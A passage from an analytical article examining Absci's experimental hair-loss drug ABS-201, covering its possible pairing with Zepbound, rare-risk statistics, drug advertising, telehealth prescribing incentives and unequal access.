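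Combining the drugs would complicate dosing in other ways too. Doctors raise the dose of Zepbound in steps to limit nausea, so a combined product would need several versions with different amounts of Zepbound but the same amount of ABS-201. A patient who stopped because of nausea would also stop getting the hair drug, although the ABS-201 already in the body would remain for months. Monthly weight-loss injections now being tested, such as Amgen's MariTide, would be a better match. But two separate injections would be simpler still, and LillyDirect or a similar service could ship them in the same box.

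The best argument for combining the treatments is that rapid weight loss can make hair fall out. In Zepbound's main obesity trial, about 5 to 6 percent of people on the drug reported hair loss, compared with 1 percent on placebo. The cause is probably the weight loss itself. The stress of losing weight pushes many follicles into the resting phase at once, and the hair falls out two or three months later. This shedding, called telogen effluvium, usually stops without treatment within about six months.

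Absci suggests in its slides that ABS-201 could prevent telogen effluvium by keeping follicles in the growth phase. The evidence comes from scalp tissue taken from three men and kept alive for six days. In Zepbound's trials, however, hair loss affected about 7 percent of women on the drug and less than 1 percent of men. The people most likely to want ABS-201 with Zepbound are therefore women. Many of them are young enough to become pregnant, and a long-lasting drug that blocks prolactin is hardest to justify for them. Most of the women would also regrow their hair without treatment.

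### Safety, advertising and access

Baldness isn't dangerous, so a drug for it has to be very safe. US law sets no separate standard for cosmetic drugs, but the FDA weighs benefits against risks and will accept much less harm from a drug that thickens hair than from one that extends life. The prolactin receptor's roles in breastfeeding, fertility and bone are a bigger obstacle for a hair-loss drug than they would be for a drug that treats a serious disease.

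Jonasson expects that Absci will need to expose about 1,500 people to ABS-201 in trials before approval, according to MarketBeat. If a side effect affects one person in 10,000, there is an 86 percent chance that none of those 1,500 will have it. The same side effect would affect 500 to 900 of the 5 to 9 million people Absci hopes could be treated each year. Rare harms can also take a long time to recognise. The European Medicines Agency confirmed suicidal thoughts as a side effect of finasteride in 2025, 28 years after the FDA approved the drug for hair loss.

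The usual reply is that adults should be free to take a small risk for something they care about, and hair loss makes some people miserable. People already accept surgery and Botox for their looks. This argument is good if buyers know the risks, but weaker for a new drug whose risks nobody has measured yet. Absci could help by following patients for years after approval and by starting with men and postmenopausal women.

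Direct advertising makes informed choice harder. The US and New Zealand are the main countries that let companies advertise prescription drugs to the public. American advertisements must give a fair account of a drug's risks, and a company can't promote an experimental drug as safe or effective. But it can draw attention to the condition before it has a drug to sell. In December 2025, the month its HEADLINE trial began, Absci (2025) announced a partnership with the retired soccer player Landon Donovan to reduce the stigma of hair loss and highlight the need for new treatments.

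Reducing stigma is a worthy aim, but Absci won't make money from men who are content to be bald, so it will have an incentive to advertise ordinary ageing as a problem that needs fixing. But people who want treatment already see many advertisements for hair products, many of which do nothing. An approved drug with published trial results would at least give them a better option to discuss with a doctor.

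The doctor may also be less independent when drugs are sold this way. In 2024 four US senators questioned Lilly and Pfizer about whether linking patients to telehealth services steered them towards the companies' own drugs. Lilly says the services are independent and their prescribers can choose whatever they think best. But patients who come through a drug maker's website have usually already decided what to ask for. For hair loss, a careful prescriber would often suggest a $10 pill first, while a med spa that earns money on each ABS-201 course would have a reason not to.

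Unequal access matters less for baldness than for most conditions, because nobody's health suffers if they can't afford the drug. It matters more for weight loss. LillyDirect helps people whose insurers won't pay, but only if they can afford several thousand dollars a year, and insurers may feel less pressure to cover a drug that patients can buy at a discount. If Absci also relied on cash sales for endometriosis, women with severe pain would have to pay out of pocket for a drug priced as a baldness treatment.
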